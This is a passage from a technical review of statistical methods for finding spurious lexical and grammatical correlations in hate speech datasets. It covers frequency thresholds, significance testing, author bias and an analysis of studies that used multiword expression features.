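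Shaib and colleagues also looked for the problem in finished models, using tasks that included judging whether tweets were positive or negative. On instructions reworded with synonyms, GPT-4o was 69% accurate with sentence structures that suited it and 36% accurate with others. OLMo 2 scored 85% and 48%, and Llama 4 Maverick scored 33% with both.

These figures are weaker evidence than they look. Shaib and colleagues counted a structure as suitable if the model had answered correctly with the original wording, and unsuitable if it hadn't. If the model failed with the original instruction, it would probably fail with a reworded version too, whatever the reason. They also couldn't confirm that GPT-4o or Llama 4 had trained on the relevant data, and they tested no reasoning models. Above all, they varied the grammar of the instruction, not of the tweet. Moderators usually keep their instruction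 fixed while the posts vary, so the result is a reason to try several wordings of the instruction, but not evidence about uneven constructions in posts.

A language model that classifies posts from a prompt hasn't learned from the moderator's labelled dataset, so it can't have picked up that dataset's imbalances in the usual way. *xList-Hate* (2026) describes evidence that prompted models perform well across datasets, which suggests that they depend less on the quirks of any one dataset. It also notes that models often disagree sharply about the same post. Prompted models may still have picked up imbalances from their own training data, which outsiders usually can't inspect. Paired posts are nearly the only way to test whether these models rely on a construction, because there is no available training set in which to count it.

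Prompted models were far less capable when Zhang and colleagues tested them. On samples of 60 posts from each dataset, the version of ChatGPT they used averaged a macro-F1 of 48, compared with 75 for BERT classifiers trained on the datasets. One explanation they offered was that the broken grammar of online hate speech confused the GPT models. Given the high scores in the 2026 test, current models are unlikely to have this problem, at least on short, clear sentences like those in HateCheck.

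### Transfer to other styles and languages

Classifiers trained on labelled posts still learn patterns that fail on other data. For the master's thesis *Modeling Offensive Language as a Distinct Class for Hate Speech Detection*, Kim (2025) trained RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on the 2017 tweets and tested it on a revised version of HateCheck. The model often classified hateful posts as clean, which Kim attributes partly to over-reliance on openly offensive words. This explanation agrees with the swear word experiment, and a classifier that depends on such words will also miss hatred expressed politely.

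*Causality Guided Representation Learning for Cross-Style Hate Speech Detection* (Zhao, Patwa and colleagues, 2026) tested this more broadly. Classifiers were trained on explicit hate, which uses slurs and direct attacks, and tested on implicit hate, which uses sarcasm, stereotypes or coded language, and vice versa. On one dataset, a BERT classifier trained on implicit hate found only 49% of the explicit hate, although 99% of its flags were correct. The failure isn't universal, since the same kind of classifier found 88% on another dataset.

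Zhao and colleagues interpret the results in both directions as reliance on surface cues. This interpretation is less clear for classifiers trained on explicit hate. On one dataset, BERT found all of the implicit hate, but only 14% of its flags were correct, so it must have flagged many harmless posts. A classifier that looked for slurs would instead have missed most implicit hate. Something else must have contributed, perhaps how the harmless posts in the training data were selected.

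In a more controlled experiment, the team had GPT-4 rewrite 1,000 explicitly hateful tweets in an implicit style, and people kept the 375 versions that best preserved the meaning and target. Two established classifiers, HateBERT and HateXplain, reached macro-F1 scores of only 0.56 and 0.55 on these, while the team's own system, trained to disregard style, reached 0.76. Because the intent stayed constant, this is stronger evidence than a comparison of separate datasets. But the rewriting removed slurs, direct insults and hostile phrasing all at once, so the experiment can't separate the effect of grammar from that of vocabulary.

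Larger models also specialise in the data they train on. Bokaei, Magdy and Webber (2026), in *When Does Hate Transfer?*, trained a separate version of Llama 3 8B on hate speech data in each of 14 languages and tested every version on all 14. The English version had a macro-F1 of 96 on English, 78 on French, 74 on Spanish and 69 on German. The Bengali version scored 42 on German, which is lower than random guessing would get on a test set with classes of equal size. Google's open models Gemma 3 and Gemma 4 showed similar patterns.

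Most of the training sets had about as many hateful posts as non-hateful ones, so class imbalance can't account for much of this. Of the factors Bokaei and colleagues measured, similarity between the languages best predicted successful transfer. That similarity includes shared vocabulary as well as grammar, and the datasets also differed in their sources, dates and definitions of hate speech. A classifier that relied only on words would produce a similar pattern.

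## What a minimum frequency threshold protects against

To test whether a classifier relies on an uneven construction, researchers first have to find constructions that really are uneven. This is difficult with rare constructions, because their few occurrences may all be in hateful posts by chance.

Suppose "sling out" occurs once in the invented corpus of 10,000 posts, and the post is hateful. Its hateful share is 100% and its likelihood ratio is infinite. Its PMI with the hateful label is $\log_2(1/0.4)$, or 1.32 bits, the highest value possible in a corpus that is 40% hateful. The construction with 240 of its 360 occurrences in hateful posts has a PMI of only 0.74 bits. A ranking by PMI puts "sling out" first, tied with every other expression that occurs only in hateful posts. If 5,000 expressions occur once each, about 2,000 of them will be in this tie by chance.

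PMI compares proportions without accounting for the amount of evidence behind them, as *Improving Pointwise Mutual Information (PMI) by Incorporating Significant Co-occurrence* (2013) points out. Ratios have the same weakness. Mildenberger (2023) notes in *Assessing keyness using permutation tests* that they tend to give very high scores to rare words whose distribution may be due to chance.

Rare words are a large part of any text. Dunning (1993) reports in *Accurate Methods for the Statistics of Surprise and Coincidence* that words occurring less than once in 50,000 words make up 20% to 30% of typical English news reports. "Landscape", "tall" and "winter" each appeared fewer than five times in his sample of half a million words. The problem is worse for multiword expressions, because most short phrases have an expected count far below one even in several million words.

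An expression that appears only once in the training data does little harm by itself, because it will seldom occur again. But if posts contain as many rare words as news reports do, a 25-word post has five to seven, and a classifier that relied on all of them would often base its decision on chance associations.

### The usual remedy

A minimum frequency threshold removes these features by ignoring anything that occurs fewer than a set number of times. The survey *Machine Learning in Automated Text Categorization* cites an example from 1961. Researchers commonly dropped words found in at most one to three training documents, or at most one to five times in total. *LScDC* (2019), a dictionary of scientific vocabulary, used a minimum of 10.

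One early motive for cutting the vocabulary was that many learning algorithms couldn't handle all of it. Another was to reduce overfitting, in which a classifier learns chance patterns in its training data. One suggestion reported in the survey is that a classifier may need 50 to 100 training examples for every word it uses.

Thresholds worked well on news stories. *A Comparative Study on Feature Selection in Text Categorization* (Yang and Pedersen, 1997) used information gain, which measures how much a word helps predict the label, to remove up to 98% of the distinct words from a Reuters collection. Accuracy improved, and a plain threshold on the number of documents containing a word performed similarly. But a news story usually contains several words that indicate its topic, while a short hateful post may contain only one word that identifies it as hateful, so a threshold could hurt performance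 more in hate speech detection.

Results on other data were mixed. In the *Durkheim Project Data Analysis Report* (2013), cutting rare words made a text classifier less accurate, but once the classifier also used pairs of words, keeping the rare ones made it worse. This may be because pairs are rarer than single words and so produce more accidental matches.

Smoothing is a gentler alternative. *Specious Sites* (2023), a study of unreliable news, adds one to every word count before calculating PMI. If we add one to the hateful and non-hateful counts of "sling out", its hateful share falls from 100% to 67%, almost the same as that of the construction with 360 occurrences. An expression that occurs twice, both times in hateful posts, still gets 75% and ranks above both. Adding one therefore makes the scores less extreme but doesn't put the best-supported features first.

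With a word-counting classifier, developers can enforce a threshold by deleting the features that fall below it. A transformer such as BERT takes the whole post as input, so a threshold only determines which constructions an analyst examines, and the model can still learn from the rarer ones.

### Testing count and skew together

Gardner and colleagues regard minimum counts as arbitrary and use a significance test instead. Let $p_0$ be the hateful share of the whole dataset, $n$ the number of times a construction occurs, and $\hat{p}$ the share of those occurrences that are in hateful posts. The test statistic is

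$$z = \frac{\hat{p} - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}$$

The denominator is the amount by which $\hat{p}$ would typically vary if the construction had nothing to do with the label. A $z$ above 1.96 or below −1.96 would then occur by chance about 5% of the time. Gardner and colleagues assumed equally common labels, but Fang, Do and colleagues (2023), in *CKBP v2*, applied the test to an unbalanced set of commonsense statements by setting $p_0$ to the dataset's own base rate. With a base rate of 40%, the test almost reverses the PMI ranking:

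| Hateful occurrences | Hateful share | PMI | $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 100% | 1.32 bits | 1.2 |
| 240 of 360 | 67% | 0.74 bits | 10.3 |
| 27 of 50 | 54% | 0.43 bits | 2.0 |
| 2,150 of 5,000 | 43% | 0.10 bits | 4.3 |

With 50 occurrences, the test detects only departures of at least about 14 points from the base rate, meaning a hateful share above 54% or below 26%. The upper limit corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 1.7. Quantity words had a ratio of 1.6 in ElSherief and colleagues' data, and a construction with that ratio would fail the test more often than not. For a ratio of 1.1, similar to the differences in plural nouns between hateful and average Reddit comments, the expected $z$ reaches 1.96 only after about 1,700 occurrences.

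The formula relies on a normal distribution, which is a poor approximation when counts are small. Dunning gives a rule of thumb that $np_0(1-p_0)$ should be above 5, which requires at least 21 occurrences at a base rate of 40%. With fewer occurrences, an analyst can calculate the exact binomial probability, as in the next examples.

The approximation fails badly when hateful posts are rare. In a stream that is 0.7% hateful, one hateful occurrence out of one gives a $z$ of 11.9, which is higher than the score of the construction with 360 occurrences in the table. Yet the exact probability of that single occurrence being in a hateful post by chance is 0.7%, or about one in 143. The rule of thumb would require 720 occurrences. Dunning warns that $z$-scores greatly overstate the significance of rare events. He proposes the log-likelihood ratio test, which compares how well two separate rates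 and one shared rate explain the counts, and which is more reliable with small samples. (Despite its name, it is a significance test and not the likelihood ratio used elsewhere here.)

### Allowing for many tests

Anyone who tests enough linguistic categories will find some that pass a significance test by luck. If 20 independent categories have no connection with the label, the chance that at least one passes at the 5% significance level is 64%. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so each of the 20 categories has to pass at 0.25%.

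Consider a category whose occurrences are all hateful. The probability of seven such occurrences by chance is $0.4^7$, or 0.0016, so seven are enough. Six are not, because $0.4^6$ is 0.0041. The required number rises slowly as the analyst tests more features:

| Features tested | Limit for each | Occurrences needed if all are hateful |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 4 |
| 20 | 0.0025 | 7 |
| 1,000 | 0.00005 | 11 |
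| 28,000 | 0.0000018 | 15 |

The last row uses the vocabulary size that Gardner and colleagues tested. A category that occurs only in harmless posts needs more evidence because those posts are more common. With 20 categories, it needs 12 occurrences.

The divisor has to count every feature the analyst looked at. Someone who ranks 28,000 words, picks the 20 most lopsided and corrects for only 20 tests will get many false positives.

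The test therefore implies a minimum count, which depends on the base rate, the skew and the number of tests. A similar calculation in *K-vec*, a 1994 method for matching words between a text and its translation, meant that two words had to appear together in at least three sections.

A fixed minimum of 20 occurrences would drop a category with seven hateful occurrences out of seven and keep one with nine out of 20, although the latter is only five points above the base rate. The test keeps the first category and drops the second. But it also keeps the construction with 2,150 hateful occurrences out of 5,000, whose likelihood ratio is just 1.13. Analysts also need to check the size of a difference, since even a certain difference can be too small to matter.

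Fang and colleagues combined the test with a minimum of 20 occurrences, on the grounds that rarer words are not statistically significant, but some can be. About 22% of the statements in their data were labelled plausible, so a word that occurred nine times, always in plausible statements, would have been significant under an exact test, even after their correction for 3,852 words. A better reason for the minimum is that the $z$ formula is inaccurate at low counts.

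A correlation can also pass the test without being spurious. Gardner and colleagues tested pairs of verbs and prepositions against a grammatical label, which records whether the final phrase belongs to the verb, as in "We ate spaghetti with forks", or to the noun, as in "We ate spaghetti with meatballs". Many pairs deviated significantly or came close, but "have" with "of" did so because English grammar almost dictates the answer, not because the dataset's makers had distorted anything.

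### Why larger datasets don't remove bias

Chance differences shrink as a dataset grows, but differences caused by biased collection persist. In Gardner and colleagues' model of biased collection, a construction's hateful share in a balanced dataset approaches $p = 1/(2-r)$ as the dataset grows, where $r$ is the probability that the dataset's makers discard a harmless post containing the construction. The typical chance error around $p$ is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, where $n$ is the number of posts in the dataset that contain the construction.

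Suppose they discard one in five such posts, so that $r$ is 0.2. The hateful share then tends to 55.6% instead of 50%:

| Occurrences | Expected hateful share | Typical chance error | Expected $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 55.6% | 7.0 points | 0.8 |
| 500 | 55.6% | 2.2 points | 2.5 |
| 5,000 | 55.6% | 0.7 points | 7.9 |

A bias that chance hides at 50 occurrences looks like a well-established fact about hateful language at 5,000. Gardner and colleagues saw this effect in SNLI, a large set of sentence pairs. A random 24% sample contained far fewer words with significant deviations than the full dataset.

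A threshold therefore removes noise but not systematic bias, and some of the features it keeps are among the most biased. Search terms are an example, because collecting tweets by searching for these terms makes them too common for any sensible minimum count to exclude. In the tweets that Waseem and Hovy collected, Wiegand and colleagues found that the search term "WomenAgainstFeminism" correlated with abuse and "gamergate" with its absence.

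In *Against statistical significance testing in corpus linguistics*, Koplenig (2019) objects to these tests altogether because collections of text don't meet the assumptions needed to draw conclusions about a language. The objection applies strongly to posts found by keyword. At best, a small p-value suggests that the same search would find the same imbalance again, not that the imbalance exists on the platform as a whole.

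### Repeated posts and prolific authors

The tests described so far also assume that each occurrence of a word is independent of the others, but a writer who uses a word once is likely to use it again. *Significance Testing of Word Frequencies in Corpora* (Lijffijt, Nevalainen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of the name "Matilda" in British fiction, which occurs 408 times in books by men and 169 times in books by women. A chi-squared test, which treats every word as independent, gives a p-value below 0.0001. But all 408 occurrences in books by men come from a single book. Tests that treat each book as one observation give p-values between 0.19 and 0.78, so there is no good evidence that men use the name more.

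To check how common the problem is, they divided the fiction texts into two groups at random, 500 times, and tested 3,302 words that each occurred at least 50 times. Since the groups differed only by chance, the p-values should have been spread evenly between 0 and 1. The chi-squared test failed this check for 57.6% of the words, and the log-likelihood ratio test, which Dunning recommended for rare words, failed for 65%. Three tests that compared whole texts failed for only 3.6% to 4.8%.

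A higher minimum count doesn't solve this, because the tests that treat words as independent failed even for some of the most frequent and widely distributed words. More occurrences helped the tests that compared whole texts, which had trouble mainly with infrequent words concentrated in a few texts.

In hate speech data, it is often better to count authors than posts. Suppose that one person wrote 200 of the 240 hateful posts containing the invented construction, and everyone else used it once. If we count each author once, 41 of the 161 people who used the construction, or 25%, used it hatefully, so what had looked like a sign of hatred becomes a weak sign of harmlessness.

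A few accounts wrote most of the hateful tweets in the Waseem and Hovy data. Arango, Pérez and Poblete (2019), in *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think*, calculated that a program that only recognised the main sexist author and the main racist one would have an F1 score of 87%. When they put all of each author's tweets in either the training data or the test data, two leading systems of the time had macro-F1 scores of only 43.9 and 34.9. Prolific authors are still an issue. *Introducing the Privacy-HSD Trade-off* (2026) uses 6,792 tweets by the ten most frequent authors in a dataset, and three of those authors wrote 97% of the tweets.

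Wiegand and colleagues suggest limiting the number of posts per author. Arango and colleagues allowed at most 250 tweets per user in each class, then added hateful tweets from another dataset. On a third dataset, the two systems' F1 scores for hate rose from about 21 to 53 and 62. Macro-F1 rose much less, from about 47 to 52 and 54, partly because the systems now flagged many more harmless tweets. Because the limit and the added tweets were tested together, we can't tell how much each contributed. A limit of 250 is also high for counting constructions, since one person could still repeat a favourite phrase often enough to exceed any usual minimum.

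Copies of the same post cause similar errors. If people share a post 30 times, every phrase in it passes a threshold of 20, even though only one person wrote it. Awal, Cao and colleagues found in *On Analyzing Annotation Consistency in Online Abusive Behavior Datasets* (2020) that more than 10% of the tweets in the Founta dataset were retweets. Most of these had inconsistent labels, so identical text could be labeled hateful in one place and normal in another. *Abuse is Contextual, What about NLP?* (2021) reports removing 2,017 duplicates from the same dataset.

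Copies can also inflate a classifier's test score. Arango and colleagues examined one system whose developers had included each hateful tweet three times before splitting the data, which put copies of the same tweet in both the training and test sets. When the researchers split the data first, the system's macro-F1 fell from 94.5 to 79.6.

Analysts can avoid many of these errors by removing copies before counting and requiring a minimum number of authors instead of occurrences. To see how much a result depends on particular people, they can use a bootstrap, one of the methods that Lijffijt and colleagues recommend. For posts, this would mean repeatedly sampling authors at random with replacement and recalculating the likelihood ratio each time. Each author is missing from about 37% of the samples, so if one person is responsible for the imbalance, the ratio will change sharply from sample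 to sample. However, many public datasets don't identify authors, often for privacy reasons.

### What a threshold discards

Some rare features matter. The forms of African American English that Harris and colleagues counted are uncommon even in tweets written in the dialect. If 500 of a dataset's 10,000 posts were in the dialect and used these forms at the same rates, about 42 would contain one of the listed auxiliary verb forms, 19 a preverbal marker such as "ain't", 12 an aspectual marker such as the "be" in "he be working out", and one a double negative or similar form. A minimum of 20 posts would exclude all of these except the auxiliary verb forms.

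A threshold that excludes aspectual markers could hide bias without removing it. If annotators had wrongly labelled most posts with these markers as hateful, a BERT classifier could learn the association, but the markers would be missing from the analyst's list of uneven constructions.

A minimum frequency can also exclude phrases associated with less common kinds of hatred. Awal and colleagues used a version of the Waseem and Hovy data, combined with Waseem's later annotations, that had 3,332 tweets labelled sexist but only 82 labelled racist. A phrase that appeared in a fifth of the racist tweets and nowhere else would occur about 16 times, so a minimum of 20 would exclude it. Such a pattern is unlikely to have arisen by chance, although one prolific author could have produced it.

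Weak evidence from many words can also be useful in combination. The survey of text categorisation describes a classifier for finding documents about population shifts in the United States. It used only the 200 words with the strongest statistical association to the topic, and it missed a document that described Americans leaving "the industrial and agricultural heartlands" in a sentence containing none of those words. A method that combined information from the whole vocabulary classified it correctly. Similarly, a hateful post may contain no common slur but several unusual expressions that together make its meaning clear.

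A person can sometimes judge an expression that is too rare for a statistical test. Six hateful occurrences of a newly coined slur would fail the corrected test for 20 categories, but a moderator who read the six posts might recognise the word immediately. Developers could therefore send rare, lopsided expressions to someone who knows the community and its dialect, instead of deleting them automatically.

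Another option is to count related expressions together. Fifty verb-particle constructions that occur twice each are too rare to test individually, but as a category they have 100 occurrences. This gives the test more data, although the total can still hide expressions that occur in only one class.

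## Selecting linguistic categories by their distribution

Developers who group rare expressions into categories can also select categories by how they are distributed across hateful and non-hateful posts. *Improving Automatic Hate Speech Detection with Multiword Expression Features* (Zampieri, Illina and Fohr, 2021) tried this with multiword expressions, groups of words that function as a unit, such as "take off" or "a lot". The paper's selection rule favours categories with many expressions found in only one class. Such expressions may help a classifier separate the classes in its training data, but they are also the most likely to reflect chance differences and quirks of the dataset, so a filter against false signals would need a different rule.

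### Expressions as input to a classifier

A multiword expression often means something that its separate words don't, as in "stand for". Zampieri and colleagues thought that marking these expressions would make tweets less ambiguous for a classifier. They took 1,855 expressions in 20 categories from a hand-annotated corpus of online reviews and searched for them in tweets. Their program reduced words to dictionary forms and allowed one extra word inside an expression, so it could find "take off" in "take it off", but it made no allowance for misspellings. An example in Zampieri's 2021 slides, *Automatic classification using deep learning of hate speech posted on the Internet*, shows the program tagging "get" and "out" in the tweet "Lets get out of EU" as a verb-particle construction.

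The study used two sets of tweets. HatEval has about 13,000 tweets labelled for hatred of women or immigrants, of which 42% are hateful. With spam removed, the Founta dataset has about 86,000 tweets, of which 62% are normal, 31% abusive and 6% hateful.

The classifier was a neural network with three branches:

- The first branch received the whole tweet as a list of 512 numbers from the Universal Sentence Encoder, a general-purpose language model.
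- The second received the category of each word, with a separate code for words outside any expression. Its layers looked for patterns across neighbouring words.
- The third received numerical representations of only the words inside expressions. These came either from word2vec, which represents a word the same way everywhere, or from BERT, which takes the surrounding words into account.

Two further layers combined the branches and produced a label. The baseline had only the first branch. The researchers trained each version nine times from different random starting points, then used a separate development set to choose the best run of each for testing.

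### More determiners in hateful tweets

The program found 4,257 expressions in the HatEval training tweets, and about a quarter of the tweets contained at least one. Only one category appeared in just one class of tweets, either hateful or non-hateful. It was a kind of light verb construction, in which a verb with little meaning of its own combines with a noun, and it occurred once, in a hateful tweet.

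Most categories occurred more often in non-hateful tweets. The gap was especially wide for verb-particle constructions and adpositions, the class that includes prepositions such as "apart from". Determiners such as "a lot", however, occurred more often in hateful tweets.

These comparisons use raw counts on the grounds that the classes are almost balanced, but a ratio of 1.38 non-hateful tweets to every hateful one matters for differences of this size. If the 589 adpositions had been equally common per tweet in both classes, about 342 would have been in non-hateful tweets and 247 in hateful ones. Class size therefore explains part of the gap for adpositions, and possibly all of it.

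For determiners, adjusting for class size has the opposite effect. Hateful tweets contained more of the 245 determiners than the other class did, so they had at least 123, which gives a likelihood ratio per tweet of about 1.4 or higher. This is close to the ratio of 1.6 for quantity words, which include expressions like "a lot", in ElSherief and colleagues' data. Determiners are the only category in the study that was clearly associated with hateful tweets.

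### What the 97% rule keeps

Zampieri and colleagues then selected categories with more than 50 occurrences and an expression overlap of less than 97%, so that at least a few occurrences were of expressions found in only one class. They call the threshold of 50 an "arbitrary value" and present the selection as a way to do a finer analysis, not as protection against spurious correlations.

Their published counts are enough to recompute the overlap of the 13 categories that pass the minimum:

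| Category | Expressions only in hateful tweets | Only in non-hateful tweets | In both | Overlap | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light verb constructions ("have option") | 9 | 10 | 36 | 65.5% | Yes |
| Idiomatic adposition phrases ("on the phone") | 9 | 36 | 134 | 74.9% | Yes |
| Nominals ("tax payer") | 25 | 36 | 189 | 75.6% | Yes |
| Semi verb-particle constructions ("walk out") | 6 | 18 | 153 | 86.4% | Yes |
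| Verbal idioms ("give a crap") | 14 | 24 | 384 | 91.0% | Yes |
| Full verb-particle constructions ("take off") | 11 | 20 | 387 | 92.6% | Yes |
| Verbs with a fixed adposition ("stand for") | 11 | 21 | 447 | 93.3% | Yes |
| Discourse expressions ("thank you") | 12 | 15 | 401 | 93.7% | Yes |
| Adjectives ("dead on") | 9 | 8 | 255 | 93.8% | Yes |
| Adverbs ("once again") | 1 | 5 | 194 | 97.0% | Yes |
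| Adpositions ("apart from") | 3 | 13 | 573 | 97.3% | No |
| Determiners ("a lot") | 1 | 2 | 242 | 98.8% | No |
| Auxiliaries ("be supposed to") | 4 | 0 | 475 | 99.2% | No |

The middle columns show the number of occurrences, not distinct expressions. For adverbs, 194 of 200 occurrences are shared, which is exactly 97%. A literal reading of "less than 97%" would exclude adverbs, but the researchers kept them.

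Determiners had the clearest skew towards hatred, but the rule discards them because it counts an expression such as "a lot" as shared even if it is much more common in one class than the other.

The rule selects for categories with expressions that occur in only one class. The ten selected categories contain 300 of the 328 occurrences of such expressions in the data. A classifier could use these expressions to label training tweets correctly, which is presumably why overlap seemed a sensible basis for selection. But many of them probably occur in only one class by chance.

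Suppose a category has 250 occurrences and no connection with the label. If it consists of 50 expressions that occur five times each, about 8% of the expressions will appear in only one class by chance. Its expected overlap is 92%, so the rule would normally keep it. If it consists of five expressions that occur 50 times each, its overlap will almost certainly be 100% and the rule will drop it. The rule therefore favours categories with many rare expressions, whether or not they are related to hatred.

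The split among nominals looks like chance. Of their 61 one-sided occurrences, 25 are in hateful tweets, and the expected number would be 26 if each belonged to a different expression and landed in a class at random. Idiomatic adposition phrases are harder to explain this way, since only nine of their 45 one-sided occurrences are in hateful tweets. Chance would rarely produce this split if all 45 were different expressions, but it could if a few phrases were repeated.

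That leaves the minimum count as the only guard against false signals, and by itself it removes only three categories, with 24 occurrences in total. Two other categories that occur at least once also fall below the minimum, but they have an overlap of 100% and would fail the other test anyway. The minimum also applies to whole categories, so a category with 55 occurrences can pass even if most of its expressions appear only once. The network's third branch receives the words of those expressions and could memorise them.

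The word list probably makes overlap look higher than it is, because a list drawn from online reviews is unlikely to contain many expressions that people use mainly in hateful tweets, and unlisted expressions aren't counted. A later doctoral thesis, *Détection des discours haineux dans les réseaux sociaux* (Zampieri, 2023), used a tagger that could recognise unlisted expressions. In hateful tweets, the tagger marked expressions such as "Uncle Tom" and "illegal immigrants".

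### Scores with all and with selected categories

Marking expressions raised macro-F1 slightly, but selecting categories made almost no difference:

| Input | HatEval | Founta |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence only (baseline) | 65.7 | 72.2 |
| All categories, word2vec | 66.3 | 72.4 |
| Selected categories, word2vec | 66.5 | 72.7 |
| All categories, BERT | 66.8 | 72.9 |
| Selected categories, BERT | 66.5 | 73.0 |

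Zampieri and colleagues report that the systems with expressions were significantly more accurate than the baseline on both datasets. Selecting categories changed the results by at most 0.3 points in either direction, and they conclude that using all the categories may be better. In their later work, five training runs of a similar network often differed by more than this.

The selection also couldn't remove any signal from the text, because the network's first branch still received the whole tweet, including every instance of "a lot". The network only stopped receiving marks for the excluded categories, which had accounted for almost a third of the expressions in the HatEval training data. The experiment therefore shows that the extra marks for determiners, adpositions and auxiliaries weren't needed, but it doesn't show whether the classifier relied on the expressions themselves.

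The errors changed more than the overall scores. With all categories and BERT, the false positive rate on HatEval fell from 41.6% to 37.9%, but the share of hateful tweets that the network detected also fell, from 75.6% to 72.4%. On Founta, the network detected more of the hateful tweets, up from 24.7% to 27.5%, but misclassified slightly more normal and abusive ones. Zampieri and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from the balance of classes in the two datasets.

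They also scored the 758 HatEval test tweets that contain at least one expression. On these, F1 rose from 67.8 to 73.9 for the hateful class and fell from 62.3 to 61.3 for the non-hateful class. Two F1 scores and the number of tweets are enough to calculate how many correct answers a classifier gave in each class, so we can roughly reconstruct where the changes happened:

| HatEval test tweets | Change in hateful tweets caught | Change in harmless tweets wrongly flagged |
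|---|---|---|
| 758 with an expression | +57 | +30 |
| 2,242 without one | −97 | −93 |
| All 3,000 | −40 | −63 |

The new network flagged more of the tweets that contained an expression and far fewer of those that didn't. Its net gain was about 23 correct answers in 3,000, and all of it came from tweets with an expression.

One explanation is that particular expressions, such as "shut up", helped the network recognise abuse. Another is that the network learned to treat the presence of any expression as a sign of hate. That could be a proxy for length, since longer tweets are more likely to contain one. To separate these explanations, someone would have to compare tweets of the same length or replace the marked expressions with single words of similar meaning.

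### The follow-up without categories

Zampieri, Ramisch and colleagues (2022), in *Identification of Multiword Expressions in Tweets for Hate Speech Detection*, replaced the categories with a yes-or-no mark for whether each word belonged to a multiword expression. They also checked how well software finds these expressions, using 500 tweets in which people had marked 362 expressions.

A dictionary of 3,255 expressions had a precision of 45.5%, a recall of 21.0% and an F1 score of 28.7. Its main weakness was that it lacked 78% of the expressions in the test tweets. A neural tagger built on BERT, which can generalise to new expressions, had a precision of 60.4%, a recall of 37.9% and an F1 score of 46.5. Its training data combined reviews and tweets, but the tweets had no category labels, so this tagger could only give yes-or-no answers.

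The 2021 counts came from a similar dictionary method with a smaller list, so they probably also contain many errors. Zampieri's thesis reports that 91 of the larger dictionary's 167 matches were wrong. For example, the dictionary tagged "go to" as an expression in a tweet about going to baseball games. Nobody has marked expressions by hand in the hate speech datasets, so nobody knows whether such errors are more common in one class. If they are, the published differences between categories could partly result from tagging errors.

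The 2022 paper also introduced a network with two branches. One receives the sentence as before, and the other receives every word of the tweet with its yes-or-no mark. Average macro-F1 over four datasets (HatEval, Founta, the tweets Davidson and colleagues released in 2017, and the Waseem and Hovy tweets) was 72.0 for the baseline, 73.3 with marks from the dictionary and 73.5 with marks from the neural tagger.

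Some of this gain has nothing to do with expressions, because the second branch also gives the network a detailed representation of each word. Zampieri measured this in the thesis by removing the marks and keeping everything else. The thesis also tests a third tagger, which adds the neural tagger's finds to the dictionary and then searches the tweets again:

| Source of the marks | F1 for finding expressions | Average macro-F1 for hate speech |
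|---|---|---|
| No marks | – | 72.6 |
| Dictionary | 28.7 | 73.5 |
| Neural tagger | 46.5 | 73.7 |
| Both combined | 49.3 | 73.3 |

The marks therefore added about one point, but the most accurate tagger gave the smallest gain. If the network benefited from knowing which words form an expression, we would expect more accurate marks to help more. The differences between taggers are too small to rule this out, but they are also consistent with the network using something all three taggers have in common, such as marking certain frequent words.

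A simple control would mark the same number of words at random, or use marks from a different tweet of the same length. If the gain remained, it wouldn't come from the expressions. The thesis's ablations don't include such a control.

In 2021, marking expressions lowered both the share of HatEval's hateful tweets that were caught and the false positive rate. In the thesis, both rose on the same dataset. The two-branch network with neural marks caught 83.5% of hateful tweets, up from 74.5%, and its false positive rate rose from 43.7% to 48.9%. Class balance can't explain this reversal, because it was the same in both experiments. Adding expressions seems to make a network flag tweets more or less readily, depending on the rest of the network.

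### Why these gains could be local

Zampieri and colleagues used two datasets in 2021 to show that their approach was "domain-independent", and four in 2022. But they trained and tested separately on each one. Their results show that the method can be applied to different datasets, but not that what a network learns from one holds for another. An expression tied to a dataset's topic would help classify its texts as much as one tied to hatred.

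The thesis gives the example of a tweet in the Waseem and Hovy data that swears at someone called Kat and tells her to shut up. The baseline labelled it normal, but the two-branch network correctly labelled it hateful. *Domain Classification-based Source-specific Term Penalization for Domain Adaptation in Hate-speech Detection* (Bose, Aletras and colleagues, 2022) lists "kat" among the ten most frequent words in this dataset, along with the hashtag of a cooking show whose female contestants attracted sexist comments. The network may have recognised the abuse, or it may have learned that tweets about Kat are often labelled hateful, and testing it on tweets from the same dataset can't show which.

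Bose and colleagues did test across datasets. Their BERT classifier had a macro-F1 of 70.0 when trained on HatEval and tested on the Waseem and Hovy tweets, but only 50.9 in the opposite direction. They got these scores even after letting the classifier adapt to unlabelled tweets from the test source. A gain of one or two points on familiar data is small compared with gaps like this, and it could easily disappear or reverse on other datasets. Zampieri names generalisation between datasets as an immediate direction for further research.

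The necessary experiment is to train a network on one dataset, with and without the marks, and test both versions on another. The four datasets from 2022 allow twelve pairs of training and test datasets. If the marks helped in most of them, they would at least carry information that isn't specific to one dataset.

### Comparing datasets to find false signals

Developers could also select categories by checking whether their link with the label persists in a dataset collected differently. Two existing methods apply this idea to single words.

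Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*, worked with reviews labelled positive or negative. They ranked words by how much attention a BERT classifier gave them, with a penalty for rare words. Then they ran the classifier on reviews from another source and looked for words whose importance had dropped. Finally, they replaced each of these words with synonyms. If the classifier's accuracy changed, they concluded that it had been relying on the word itself rather than its meaning.

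People then judged whether the 50 highest-ranked words at each stage really were shortcuts, meaning words that didn't determine the sentiment:

| Reviews | After ranking | After comparing datasets | After trying synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 2% | 4% | 32% |
| Restaurants | 18% | 30% | 56% |
| Kitchen products | 78% | 100% | 100% |

Comparing datasets was not enough for the film reviews, where 96% of the words flagged as spurious were legitimate evidence. Wang and colleagues explain that a word like "ambitious" is real praise for a film but rarely appears in restaurant reviews, so it looks as unstable as a director's name. The kitchen reviews were easier because the classifier had relied on brand names such as Cuisinart.

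Bose and colleagues designed their method for hate speech. They train a simple classifier to tell which dataset a post comes from, and look for words that both identify the dataset and influence the hate speech classifier. During training, they penalise the hate speech classifier for relying on those words. In the Waseem and Hovy data, the words included "football", "commentary" and "gaming". Average macro-F1 across six pairs of training and test datasets rose from 58.1 to 60.5, and the improvement was significant in four of them.

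They also tried penalising every word whose frequency differed significantly between the two datasets, but average macro-F1 was 57.9, slightly below the baseline. A difference in frequency alone is therefore a poor reason to distrust a word. A change in the word's relationship with the label matters more. Their method doesn't test for this directly, because it chooses words without using labels from the second dataset. It also ignores very common function words, so it cannot select a determiner or a preposition.

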